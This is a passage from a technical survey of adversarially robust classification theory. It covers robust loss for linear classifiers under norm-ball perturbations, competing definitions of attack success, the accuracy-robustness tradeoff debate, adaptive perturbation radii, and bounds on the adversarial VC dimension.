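Montasser, Goel and colleagues prove the formula for b = 0, and the same argument works for any b. Every point of the ball has the form x + v, where v has norm at most r. Moving from x to x + v changes y(w·x + b) by y(w·v). By the definition of the dual norm, the largest decrease is r‖w‖\*, and some v achieves it. The lowest value in the ball is therefore y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖\*, and the classifier makes a mistake somewhere in the ball exactly when this value is 0 or less.

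For example, let w = (3, 4), b = 0, x = (1, 0), y = +1 and r = 0.5. The score is 3.

| Norm of the ball | Dual norm of w | Score needed to avoid a loss | Worst point | Score there | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | above 2.5 | (0.7, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ℓ∞ (maximum norm) | 7 | above 3.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 1 |

At this input and radius, the classifier is robust in the Euclidean norm but not in the ℓ∞ norm. The worst Euclidean perturbation moves the input directly against w, while the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers both coordinates by the full 0.5. The classifier is robust at every radius strictly below the score divided by the dual norm of w. This robust radius is 3/5 = 0.6 for Euclidean balls and 3/7, or about 0.43, for ℓ∞ balls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies it with the normalised margin. The margin must be normalised because multiplying w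 and b by 10 multiplies every score by 10 without changing any prediction.

The two norms can differ much more when there are many coordinates. For a picture with 784 pixels and weights that are each 0.1 or −0.1, the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 78.4 and the ℓ2 norm is 2.8. At r = 0.05, an ℓ∞ perturbation can lower the score by 0.05 × 78.4 = 3.92, even though each pixel contributes only 0.005. A Euclidean perturbation of the same radius can lower it by at most 0.05 × 2.8 = 0.14.

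How the classifier treats a score of 0 affects only ties. Cullina and colleagues let a half-space output ⊥ on its boundary, which counts as wrong for both labels, as in the formula above. If the classifier outputs +1 there instead, as the thresholds in the earlier examples do, the condition for counting an example labelled +1 as wrong becomes a strict inequality. With w = 1 and b = −t, a positive example is counted wrong when t > x − r and a negative one when t ≤ x + r, which are the conditions used in the threshold table.

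The robust risk of a linear classifier combines the ordinary errors of two shifted half-spaces, one for each label. For examples labelled −1, the robust mistakes are the ordinary mistakes of the half-space with b raised by r‖w‖\*. For examples labelled +1, they are those of the half-space with b lowered by the same amount. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses these half-spaces to bound how far the empirical robust risk can differ from the robust risk.

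To learn a robust half-space, the learner therefore has to find a w with ‖w‖\* = 1 and an offset b for which y(w·x + b) is rarely r or less. This is nearly equivalent to the older problem of learning with a margin, and *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) builds on that near-equivalence.

### What "generalises" does not mean

The ordinary loss is a special case of the robust loss, but this does not make robust learning a special case of ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues remark that modifying the class or the loss does not, in general, turn robust learning into supervised learning. They place it instead in what Vladimir Vapnik called "General Learning", where the learner chooses among options, each option has a loss on each example, and the aim is a low expected loss. This loss can be defined in any way, whereas in supervised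 learning it has to come from comparing y with a prediction at x.

We cannot always replace each h in the class with a classifier g, with outputs −1 and +1, whose ordinary loss equals the robust loss of h. If h uses both labels in U(x), its robust loss is 1 on both (x, +1) and (x, −1). But g is wrong on exactly one of these examples, because its prediction at x matches one label and not the other.

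Keeping H and changing the loss does not work either if the new loss depends only on h(x) and y. The thresholds 2.1 and 2.3 make identical predictions on the four training examples above, so any such loss gives them the same empirical risk, but their empirical robust risks at radius 0.5 are 1/4 and 1/2.

Half-spaces avoid this difficulty because the normalised score at x gives both the predicted label and the distance from x to the boundary, which is enough to compute the robust loss. Cullina and colleagues define such a signed distance for any classifier, and when the perturbation regions are balls, it determines the robust loss apart from ties. For a general class, though, this has the same problem as their corrupted classifiers, because a learner could return a function that is not the signed distance of any classifier.

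The difference also affects which problems are learnable. By the classical theorem, ERM succeeds in ordinary binary classification whenever any learner does. Montasser and colleagues give a robust problem on which every proper learner, including RERM, fails but an improper learner succeeds. That problem cannot be rewritten as an ordinary one with the same loss class, because doing so would contradict the classical theorem.

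### Classical lower bounds carry over

A guarantee that holds for every perturbation map must also hold for U(x) = {x}, where robust learning is the same as ordinary learning. A robust learner with such a guarantee therefore needs at least as many examples as an ordinary learner. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* uses this argument to show that its upper bounds are optimal. The argument also applies to improper learners, because the classical lower bounds for ordinary learning cover them.

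The argument excludes trivial classes. If H contains only one classifier, the learner can return it without seeing any data. If H contains only a classifier and its exact opposite, a single example identifies the correct one in the realizable setting.

The identity map, U(x) = {x}, proves the lower bound for guarantees that cover all maps, but the bound need not hold for each map separately. For example, let U(x) be the whole input space for every x. A classifier then has a robust loss of 0 on an example (x, y) only if it gives every input the label y, so every classifier that uses both labels has a robust risk of 1. The learner only has to choose between always answering −1 and always answering +1, and the number of examples this takes does not depend on d.

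The classical lower bounds do hold for half-spaces and balls of a fixed radius r > 0. Take p + 1 points that half-spaces shatter. For each labelling, choose a half-space that produces it and whose boundary passes through none of the points. Scale up the points and half-spaces together until every point is more than r from every boundary. Each labelling then comes from a half-space that is constant on the ball around each point, so its robust risk equals its ordinary risk for any distribution on these points. The learner's robust risk is at least its ordinary risk, because balls contain their centres. Since the classical proofs place their hard distributions on a shattered set, a robust learner needs as many examples as an ordinary learner does.

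Any upper bound that holds for every perturbation map U also holds for ordinary learning, which is the case U(x) = {x}. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* uses this fact to give a short proof of the optimal realizable rate for the ordinary loss.

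## What happens when nearby points have different labels

If U(x) contains a possible input z whose correct label differs from x's, a classifier that labels both correctly gets a robust loss of 1 on x. This happened at every input in the striped example.

Whether this is fair depends on where z comes from. In the bonus example of Feige and colleagues, a manager may report 40 hours for an employee who worked 38. The right decision is the one for 38 hours, even though some other employee may really have worked 40. But if someone repaints a few pixels of a handwritten 3 until everyone reads it as an 8, "3" is no longer the right answer, and the loss still counts "8" as an error.

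### Three definitions of a successful attack

Suppose that a function c gives the correct label of every input, perturbed or not. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(z) with. Replacing x by a point z in U(x) counts as a successful attack

- under *prediction change*, if h(z) ≠ h(x);
- under *corrupted instance*, if h(z) ≠ c(x);
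- under *error region*, if h(z) ≠ c(z).

Under each definition, the risk is the probability that U(x) contains a point where the attack succeeds. The corrupted-instance risk is the robust risk.

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball". The name "constant in the ball" is slightly misleading, because h must also classify x correctly. The prediction-change definition requires only that the prediction stay constant, so a classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies it perfectly. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that such a classifier's accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes.

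If c is constant on every perturbation region, then c(z) = c(x), so the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal for every classifier. If h labels x correctly, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree at x. All three risks are therefore equal when c is constant on the regions and h makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) consider the condition on c realistic for images and speech, where a small enough change rarely alters a person's judgement.

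The following example distinguishes all three. It is a small case of the problem that Diochnos and colleagues studied in 2018. The input consists of three bits, all eight inputs are equally likely, and the adversary may flip at most one bit. The correct label is +1 when the first bit is 1. The classifier h outputs +1 only when all three bits are 1.

| Input | Correct label | Output of h | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
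|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | −1 | −1 | no | no | yes |
| 001 | −1 | −1 | no | no | yes |
| 010 | −1 | −1 | no | no | yes |
| 011 | −1 | −1 | yes | yes | no |
| 100 | +1 | −1 | no | yes | yes |
| 101 | +1 | −1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 110 | +1 | −1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 111 | +1 | +1 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Risk** | | | **4/8** | **5/8** | **7/8** |

Flipping the first bit of 000 changes the correct label to +1, but h still outputs −1. This is a mistake only if we judge h by the correct label of the new input, 100. Flipping the first bit of 011 makes h output +1, which is correct for 111 but wrong for 011.

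The difference can be much larger with more bits. Suppose h requires 100 particular bits to be 1, while the correct label requires only five of them. By a formula in the 2018 paper, changing the output of h takes about 50 flips on average when the bits are random, so a person who measured only prediction change would think h very robust. But an adversary can reach a point where h is wrong with at most six flips, by setting the five relevant bits to 1 and, if the other 95 are all 1, changing one of them to 0.

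The correct classifier c always has a risk of 0 under the error-region definition, but under the robust 0/1 loss, other classifiers may have a lower risk than c. Gourdeau gives the example of parity functions, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so if a perturbation can flip one bit, c has a robust risk of 1, while a constant classifier has a robust risk of 1/2 under the uniform distribution. If the correct label is instead +1 only when three given bits are all 1, c has a robust risk of 1/2 under the same conditions, and a classifier that always answers −1 has a robust risk of 1/8.

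The robust 0/1 loss is more practical, though, because it requires only the correct label of x. The error-region definition requires the correct label of z, which a training sample usually doesn't contain, and Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) note in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that this makes it hard to measure.

Missing labels can also make learning impossible. Gourdeau gives an argument in which the correct label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits are equal in every input drawn from the distribution. No sample can tell the learner which rule is correct, but flipping one of the two bits makes the rules disagree. Even with unlimited data, the error-region risk of whatever classifier the learner returns is at least 1/2 under one of the rules. The problem is easy for the robust 0/1 loss, but only because the best possible risk is so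 high. If 11 and 00 are equally likely as the first two bits, no classifier has a robust risk below 1/2, and a constant classifier achieves 1/2 without any data.

### Two points at two distances

Let U(x) be the interval [x − 0.5, x + 0.5]. Suppose the input is 0, with label −1, with probability 0.6, and 0.8, with label +1, with probability 0.4. The perturbation regions are [−0.5, 0.5] and [0.3, 1.3], which overlap between 0.3 and 0.5. Any label a classifier gives to the point 0.4 is wrong for one of the two examples. The less likely example has probability 0.4, so no classifier has a robust risk below 0.4.

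The threshold 0.6 achieves this minimum. It labels the whole region around 0 correctly and errs only on the part of the region around 0.8 that lies below 0.6. It labels the points 0 and 0.8 themselves correctly, so its ordinary risk is 0. A classifier that always answers −1 has the same robust risk of 0.4, but its ordinary risk is also 0.4. RERM may return either classifier, as with the thresholds earlier.

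If the second input moves from 0.8 to 0.4 and everything else stays the same, its region becomes [−0.1, 0.9], which contains 0, and the region around 0 contains 0.4. A classifier that labels both inputs correctly uses both labels in each region, so **every classifier with an ordinary risk of 0 has a robust risk of 1**. Always answering −1 still gives a robust risk of 0.4. Any classifier with a robust risk of 0.4 must label the whole region around 0 with −1, including the point 0.4, so its ordinary risk is also 0.4.

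Overlapping regions make some robust loss unavoidable, but they don't by themselves force a classifier to mislabel an original input. That happens when possible inputs lie inside each other's regions. For two inputs 0.4 apart with these probabilities, the lowest robust risk depends on the radius as follows:

- for r below 0.2, it is 0, because the regions are disjoint;
- for r from 0.2 up to but not including 0.4, it is 0.4, and some optimal classifier labels both inputs correctly;
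- for r of 0.4 or more, it is 0.4, and every optimal classifier mislabels the input 0.4.

The same reasoning works for any discrete distribution in which each input has one correct label, if each region contains its own input and no possible input with a different label. Changing a classifier with the lowest robust risk to output the correct label at every possible input removes all its ordinary mistakes. An example with no robust loss still has none, because the possible inputs in its region all share its label. The corrected classifier therefore still has the lowest robust risk. It may fall outside H, however, so a learner restricted to H can face a conflict between robust and ordinary accuracy that an unrestricted learner would avoid.

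### The best robust classifier of all

The ordinary Bayes classifier has the lowest risk among all classifiers, not just those in H, and an adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest robust risk among them. The many optimal classifiers in the two-point examples above are adversarial Bayes classifiers.

A classifier can have zero robust loss on a set of examples exactly when no two examples with opposite labels have overlapping perturbation regions. The lowest robust risk is therefore the smallest total probability of examples we must remove to eliminate every such overlap. With the inputs 0 and 0.8, we remove the less likely one, so the lowest robust risk is 0.4. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) describe a practical method called adversarial pruning, which applies the same idea to training data. It removes examples until the remaining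 classes are far enough apart.

If only countably many examples are possible, some classifier minimises the robust risk, whatever the perturbation regions. Take a sequence of classifiers whose robust risks approach the lowest possible value, and pass to a subsequence on which the loss on each example is eventually constant. If the losses on two examples both settle at 0, some classifier in the subsequence has no loss on either, so their regions are disjoint if their labels differ. The classifier that outputs +1 on the regions of the positive examples whose losses settle at 0, and −1 everywhere else, therefore has no loss on any example whose loss settles at 0, so its robust risk is the minimum.

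Proving that some classifier minimizes the robust risk is harder for continuous distributions, partly because of the measurability problems described earlier. In 2021, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri gave general sufficient conditions for such a classifier to exist, and closed balls in p-dimensional space satisfy them. Where a minimizer may not exist, a classifier whose robust risk is within a tiny amount of the infimum is almost as good.

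For balls of radius r, let h_r be an adversarial Bayes classifier and h_0 an ordinary one. Let m(r) be the probability that x lies within r of a point to which h_0 gives a different label. Then

R(h_r) ≤ R_U(h_r) ≤ R_U(h_0) ≤ R(h_0) + m(r).

The outer inequalities come from splitting the robust risk into ordinary and boundary error, and the middle one holds because h_r is optimal for the robust loss. If 2 per cent of inputs lie within r of the boundary, the best robust classifier's ordinary risk is at most 0.02 higher than that of h_0. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) prove this bound in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* and call m(r) the margin rate. They choose h_0 to label points outside the support (the set where inputs can occur) like the nearest part of the support.

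As r shrinks to 0, R(h_r) approaches R(h_0) for every distribution on p-dimensional space, even if some inputs lie exactly on the boundary of h_0. For any η > 0, we can choose a closed, bounded set of inputs that h_0 labels +1 and another that it labels −1, which together leave out a probability of at most η. The two sets are a positive distance apart. Once r is less than half that distance, the classifier that labels each point like the nearer set has a robust risk of at most R(h_0) + η. The robust risk of h_r is no higher, so R(h_r) is also at most R(h_0) + η.

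Two classifiers can have similar risks and still disagree on many inputs. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the label agree with the sign of x with probability 0.55. The threshold at 0 is the best ordinary classifier, with a risk of 0.45. At r = 0.1, it has a robust loss of 1 on the tenth of inputs nearest to 0, so its robust risk is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505. A classifier that always answers +1 has a robust risk of 0.5, which is the minimum. Its ordinary risk is only 0.05 above the best, but it disagrees with the threshold on half of all inputs. Chowdhury and Urner give a similar example in two dimensions. They also show that if every input has a single correct label, h_r and h_0 disagree with probability at most m(r).

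In the one-dimensional example, the threshold 0 becomes optimal again once r drops below 1/11. More generally, the probability that h_r and h_0 disagree on an input whose two labels are not equally likely tends to 0 as r shrinks to 0. This does not guarantee that they rarely disagree at a fixed radius.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Networks trained to resist perturbations tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that this may be unavoidable with any training method and any amount of data. They supported the claim with a distribution on which any very accurate classifier has a high robust risk.

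In their distribution, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also k weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. A single weak feature predicts y only slightly better than chance, but the average of all k can predict it accurately. For k = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99 per cent of the time.

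An adversary that can change each feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, can shift every weak feature by that amount against y. Their average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign is wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The strong feature is −1 or +1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

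Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination of the features avoids the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy. If a classifier's ordinary risk is at most α, its robust accuracy is at most 19α. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent.

The number 19 is 0.95/0.05. After the attack, a positive example whose strong feature is correct has the same distribution as an unattacked negative example whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier cannot distinguish the two, so an answer of +1 is right for the attacked example and wrong for the unattacked one. These attacked examples are 19 times as common as the unattacked examples they match, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. This resembles the case of the two inputs 0.4 apart, since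 the adversary moves examples of one class to where the other class naturally occurs.

Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes are too far apart for this. They computed the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image of another class in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects), SVHN (house numbers) and some of the ImageNet classes (photographs). They compared the smallest distance in each dataset with the radius that researchers usually allow the adversary.

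| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Perturbation regions around points with different labels don't overlap if the points are more than twice the radius apart, which holds in all four datasets with a few exceptions. Test images were slightly farther still from training images of another class. The SVHN figure leaves out three exceptions among 73,257 training examples, including a duplicated picture with conflicting labels. The exceptions in Restricted ImageNet were three duplicated pairs and two very noisy pictures.

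When the classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class has zero robust risk, because a perturbed input z is at most r from its original class and therefore more than r from any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, and that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues produces the conflict because its classes overlap. The weak features in that distribution are normally distributed, so either class can produce any value, and the theorem applies only when the radius is at least 2η, the distance between the class means in each weak feature.

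The measurements are good evidence against overlapping classes as the explanation for these benchmarks at these radii. They are weaker evidence about the underlying distributions, since a larger sample may contain closer pairs, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness beyond the data. Separation also depends on how distance is measured. Turning a 3 into an 8 is a large change in ℓ∞ because some pixels change completely, but it may alter only a small part of the image. Gourdeau uses such digits to argue that a margin between classes isn't always realistic for MNIST.

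The existence proof also doesn't help anyone find the classifier. It uses only the distances between classes, so if all the training pictures are far from one another, it would apply equally well to random labels. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the trained networks performed much worse than this classifier. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 per cent accuracy on test pictures and 0 per cent under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5 and 43.5 per cent. On its training pictures, however, the adversarially trained network was right 93.5 per cent of the time under attack.

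A network that resists attacks on its training pictures but not on new ones is failing to generalise. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, helped a little. With one of Zhang and colleagues' methods, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent, but ordinary accuracy stayed near 84.5 per cent, about nine points below that of ordinary training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar diagnosis and stresses the amount of training data. For these benchmarks, the loss of accuracy therefore looks more like a failure of learning than a consequence of the definition, though the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues remains true for data whose classes do overlap.

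### Regions that adapt to the data

If a fixed radius is too large in some places, the robustness requirement can be changed. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the conflict between robustness and accuracy to a robust error that requires constant output around every input, and proposes a different error measure. Other approaches still require constant output but vary the size of the region with the distance to the other class.

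Chowdhury and Urner illustrate the need for this with four inputs in the plane. The two classes are at heights 0.9 and 1.1 on the left, and at heights 0.9 and 2 on the right. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for any fixed radius up to 0.1, the largest the left side permits. On the right, this boundary is only 0.1 from the lower point, and the fixed-radius loss does not penalize that, although a boundary could stay 0.55 away from both points there.

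Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, take as their ideal a Bayes classifier, which has the best possible ordinary accuracy. It gives every point outside the support the label of the nearest point inside it. They prove that no equally accurate classifier is more robust everywhere, although some are more robust in certain places. Their learning methods aim to keep the label constant on regions that grow towards the ideal classifier's.

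The adaptive robust loss of Chowdhury and Urner starts from essentially the same ideal. For each x, it uses the largest ball around x on which the ideal classifier is constant. A classifier h has a loss of 1 at x if it mislabels x or is not constant on that ball. The ideal classifier is constant there by definition, so its adaptive robust loss equals its ordinary loss, and robustness no longer conflicts with accuracy.

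The learner cannot compute this loss, because the ideal classifier depends on the unknown distribution D. Chowdhury and Urner therefore estimate the radius from the sample, as a fraction of the distance from each training input to the nearest one with the opposite label. If the fraction is one half and the regions are open balls, regions with different labels never overlap. For the earlier sample (1, −1), (2, −1), (2.6, +1) and (4, +1), the radii are 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 1. The threshold 2.3 is the only one with zero loss on all four regions.

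They also use the regions for training. Their method draws random points from each ball, labels them with the label of the ball's centre, and gives each new input the label of the nearest such point. If every input has one correct label, the ordinary risk of this method tends to 0 as the sample grows. The guarantee does not cover the adaptive robust loss, and it requires a great many examples when inputs have many coordinates. For inputs with p coordinates, the sample size in the theorem contains the factor (3√p/s)^p, where s is the largest radius whose margin rate is at most ε. For p = 10 and s = 0.3, that factor alone is 10^15. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, develop the same approach into a method for choosing radii from data.

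Label noise can make the estimated radii too small. The duplicated SVHN picture with conflicting labels would get a radius of 0, and a single mislabelled neighbour can shrink the region around a clear example. If both labels can occur throughout a continuous distribution, the distance to the nearest opposite label tends to 0 everywhere as the sample grows, so the robustness requirement vanishes. Guarantees that assume a perturbation map fixed in advance also don't cover regions that depend on the sample.

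The biggest drawback of an adaptive radius is that it depends on the data rather than on what the adversary can do. In the four-example sample, the threshold 2.3 passes the adaptive test at the input 2 because the radius there is only 0.3. An attacker who can add 0.5 can still change that input to 2.5, which the classifier mislabels.

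## When minimising the empirical robust loss is enough

RERM succeeds whenever the empirical robust risk is close to the robust risk for every classifier in H at once. Each classifier in H defines a function that maps a labelled example (x, y) to the classifier's robust loss on that example, and these functions form the robust loss class. Cullina and colleagues call the VC dimension of this class, written v here, the adversarial VC dimension.

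The classical proof of uniform convergence needs a bound on the number of loss patterns, where a pattern records which of the n examples a classifier gets wrong. By Sauer's lemma, the robust loss class produces at most (en/v)^v patterns when n ≥ v. If v is finite, the rest of the proof goes through with v in place of d, and RERM comes as close as we like to the lowest robust risk in H. The number of examples that suffices is of order

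- (v·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting;
- (v + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

Cullina and colleagues prove the agnostic bound with v·log(v/ε) in place of v, and note that chaining improves it.

In the simplest case, H contains only N classifiers, so the loss class has at most N functions. Shattering v examples requires 2^v functions, so v is at most log₂ N, however large the perturbation regions are.

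If v is infinite, RERM can fail. For every n, the loss class then shatters some set of 2n examples. Let D be uniform on that set. Some classifier in H has zero loss on all 2n examples, so the problem is realizable. For any training sample of size n, another classifier in H has zero loss on the sample and a loss of 1 on every other example in the set. RERM may return this classifier, whose robust risk is at least 1/2 because the sample contains at most half of the set. RERM is therefore guaranteed to succeed, however it breaks ties, if and only if v is finite.

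A class can be learnable by other means even when v is infinite. For example, let the inputs be 0, 1, 2, ..., and let U(x) = {0, x}. For every set A of positive integers, let H contain the classifier h_A that labels the members of A with −1 and everything else with +1. Every h_A labels 0 with +1, so it has a loss of 1 on any example labelled −1. On (x, +1), it has a loss of 1 exactly when x is in A. The loss class therefore shatters arbitrarily large sets of examples labelled +1, so v is infinite. But the classifier that always answers +1 (the case where A is empty) never has a higher loss than any other member of H, so a learner can return it without seeing any data. The VC dimension of H is also infinite, which agrees with the remark in Montasser's thesis that robust learning does not require a finite d.

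Whether RERM is safe therefore depends on v. A small d does not guarantee a small v, since Montasser and colleagues found classes with d = 1 and arbitrarily large v. To bound v, we need to know something about the regions or the classifiers.

### Regions with at most k points

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022) studies adversaries with at most k choices for each input. In this case v is at most of order d·log k. *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory* (Attias, 2024) also presents this result.

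The bound follows from counting labels. The regions of n examples contain at most nk points between them. By Sauer's lemma, H can label these points in at most (enk/d)^d ways when nk ≥ d. The labels on a region determine whether the classifier makes a mistake there, so two classifiers that agree on all the points have the same loss pattern. There are therefore at most (enk/d)^d loss patterns. Shattering n examples takes 2^n patterns, which is possible only if

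2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d.

The inequality fails once n is large enough. To see where, write m for n/d and take logarithms, which gives m ≤ log₂(ekm). Since log₂ m is never more than m/2 + 0.09, m is at most 2·log₂ k + 3.1. Hence

**v ≤ d·(2·log₂ k + 3.1).**

For d = 10, solving the inequality directly gives somewhat smaller numbers:

| Points per region, k | Largest n the inequality allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
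| 10 | 77 |
| 100 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 153 |
| 1,000,000 | 260 |

The bound for an adversary with a million choices per input is thus less than nine times the bound for an adversary with one. In Feige and colleagues' bonus example, where a manager can report nine versions of an employee's record, n can be at most 75 under the inequality.

The inequality isn't tight. When k = 1, v equals d, so the true value in the first row is 10, not 30. Most of that slack comes from using the convenient form of Sauer's lemma. If we count the subsets of at most ten points exactly, we get 10 for k = 1 and 112 for k = 100. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a cruder count, (nk)^d, and get a bound of order d·log(dk).

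The bound on v cannot drop the factor log k entirely. For any m, the construction of Montasser and colleagues with d = 1 shatters m examples and needs only 2^(m−1) points in each region besides x. Then k = 2^(m−1) + 1, so v is at least about log₂ k.

Combining the bound on v with uniform convergence, Attias gives sample complexities of order

- (d·log k·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting;
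- (d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

A single run of RERM achieves both, although a vote among several robust minimisers can do without the log k.

On a computer every region is finite, so RERM learns on images if d is finite. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, and the adversary can change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. That is 25 levels either way, or 51 values per pixel, so k can be as large as 51^784. Its logarithm is about 4,450, and the inequality allows v to be about 4,460 times d. The guarantee therefore requires thousands of times as many examples as in ordinary learning. A useful bound for balls in many dimensions has to use more than the number of points.

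Attias and colleagues also give a bound for mixtures of classifiers that grows roughly in proportion to k, of order (kd·(log kd)^c + log(1/δ))/ε² for any c above 3/2. The learner returns a mixture and is compared with the best mixture, under the fractional loss that Feige and colleagues defined. If 40 per cent of the classifiers in a mixture err on each corrupted version of x, the mixture has a loss of 0.4, while a majority vote among the same classifiers has a robust 0/1 loss of 0. Mixtures may combine any number of classifiers and their losses are fractions, so counting patterns of zeros and ones no longer works. Attias and colleagues list as an open problem whether roughly d·log k/ε² examples are enough for mixtures as well.

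### Linear classifiers and norm balls

For infinite regions, *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) counts two patterns on the original inputs instead of the labels in the regions. If x belongs to U(x), the robust loss of h is 1 when h mislabels x or when x lies in the margin set of h, which is the set of inputs x for which h is not constant on U(x). The loss pattern on n examples then depends only on the labels h gives the n inputs and on which of them lie in the margin set. If the margin sets of the classifiers in H have VC dimension m, Sauer's lemma bounds both counts, and v is at most of order D·log D with D = d + m. Half-spaces with norm balls meet this condition, because the margin set of a half-space is a band along its boundary.

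Cullina and colleagues found the exact value of v for half-spaces. They assume that all regions have the same shape, so that U(x) consists of the points x + u with u in a fixed set B. The set B must be non-empty, closed, convex and symmetric about the origin. If V is the largest linear subspace contained in B, then

**v = p + 1 − dim V.**

A ball of finite radius contains no line through the origin, so dim V = 0 and v = p + 1, which is the ordinary VC dimension of half-spaces. For images with 784 pixels, v is 785 for every norm and every finite radius. The best robust risk in the class may be much worse than the best ordinary risk, but the general guarantee for coming within ε of the best robust risk needs no more examples than the guarantee for ordinary risk. This result answered a question that Schmidt and colleagues raised in 2018.

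The proof relies on the margin formula. If we scale each half-space so that ‖w‖\* = 1, its robust loss on (x, y) is 0 exactly when y(w·x + b) is greater than r. If three examples lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the score w·x + b at 1 is the average of the scores at 0 and 2. Suppose first that all three are labelled +1. If both outer scores exceed r, the middle one does too, so no half-space has a loss on the middle example alone. If the middle label is −1 instead, let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the scores multiplied by their labels. Then z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ = 0 for every half-space, so the three cannot all exceed r, and at least one example always has a loss. Some loss pattern is missing in both cases, so the loss class does not shatter the three examples.

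The same thing happens in p dimensions. Let z_i = y_i(w·x_i + b). These n numbers depend linearly on the p + 1 numbers in w and b. If n is greater than p + 1, there are coefficients λ_1, …, λ_n, not all 0, such that the sum of λ_i z_i is 0 for every half-space. If the sum of the λ_i is negative, we reverse all their signs. At least one λ_i is then positive.

Consider the pattern with no loss where λ_i is positive and a loss everywhere else. A half-space that produced it would have z_i > r where λ_i is positive and z_i ≤ r elsewhere, so the sum of λ_i(z_i − r) would be positive. But that sum equals −r times the sum of the coefficients, which is at most 0. No half-space produces this pattern, and v is therefore at most p + 1. (Constant classifiers add no new patterns, because a half-space with a very distant boundary behaves in the same way on any finite sample.)

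For the other direction, we can reuse the p + 1 scaled-up points from the earlier lower bound for half-spaces. Each labelling of these points comes from some robust half-space, so the loss class shatters them too.

The upper bound holds even if the radius varies between examples. If the ball around x_i has radius r_i, we choose the signs so that the sum of λ_i r_i is not negative, and the argument works as before. The norm must be the same for every example, because the proof scales each w only once for all of them.

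The subspace V matters when an adversary can change some feature without limit. Suppose inputs have three coordinates, and the adversary may move the first two by up to r and set the third to anything. B then contains a line, and v is 3 instead of the usual 4. Any half-space that gives the third coordinate a non-zero weight has a robust loss of 1 on every example, so the learner is in effect choosing among half-spaces in the other two coordinates. The adversary raises the lowest achievable risk but reduces the number of examples needed to approach it.

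Cullina and colleagues also show that v can be larger than d. On the grid of points with whole-number coordinates in p dimensions, the class of classifiers that label a single point +1 has d = 1, but its v is at least p when the perturbation regions are ℓ∞ balls of radius 1.

### Neural networks

Qi and Wilder tried to extend the theorem on half-spaces to networks in which every neuron outputs the sign of a weighted sum. For a network with E connections, they claim that v is of order E·log E, which is also a standard bound on its ordinary VC dimension. Each neuron is a half-space, so they bound the number of patterns each one can produce, using the theorem of Cullina and colleagues for the first layer. Multiplying these bounds gives at most (en)^E patterns for the whole network.

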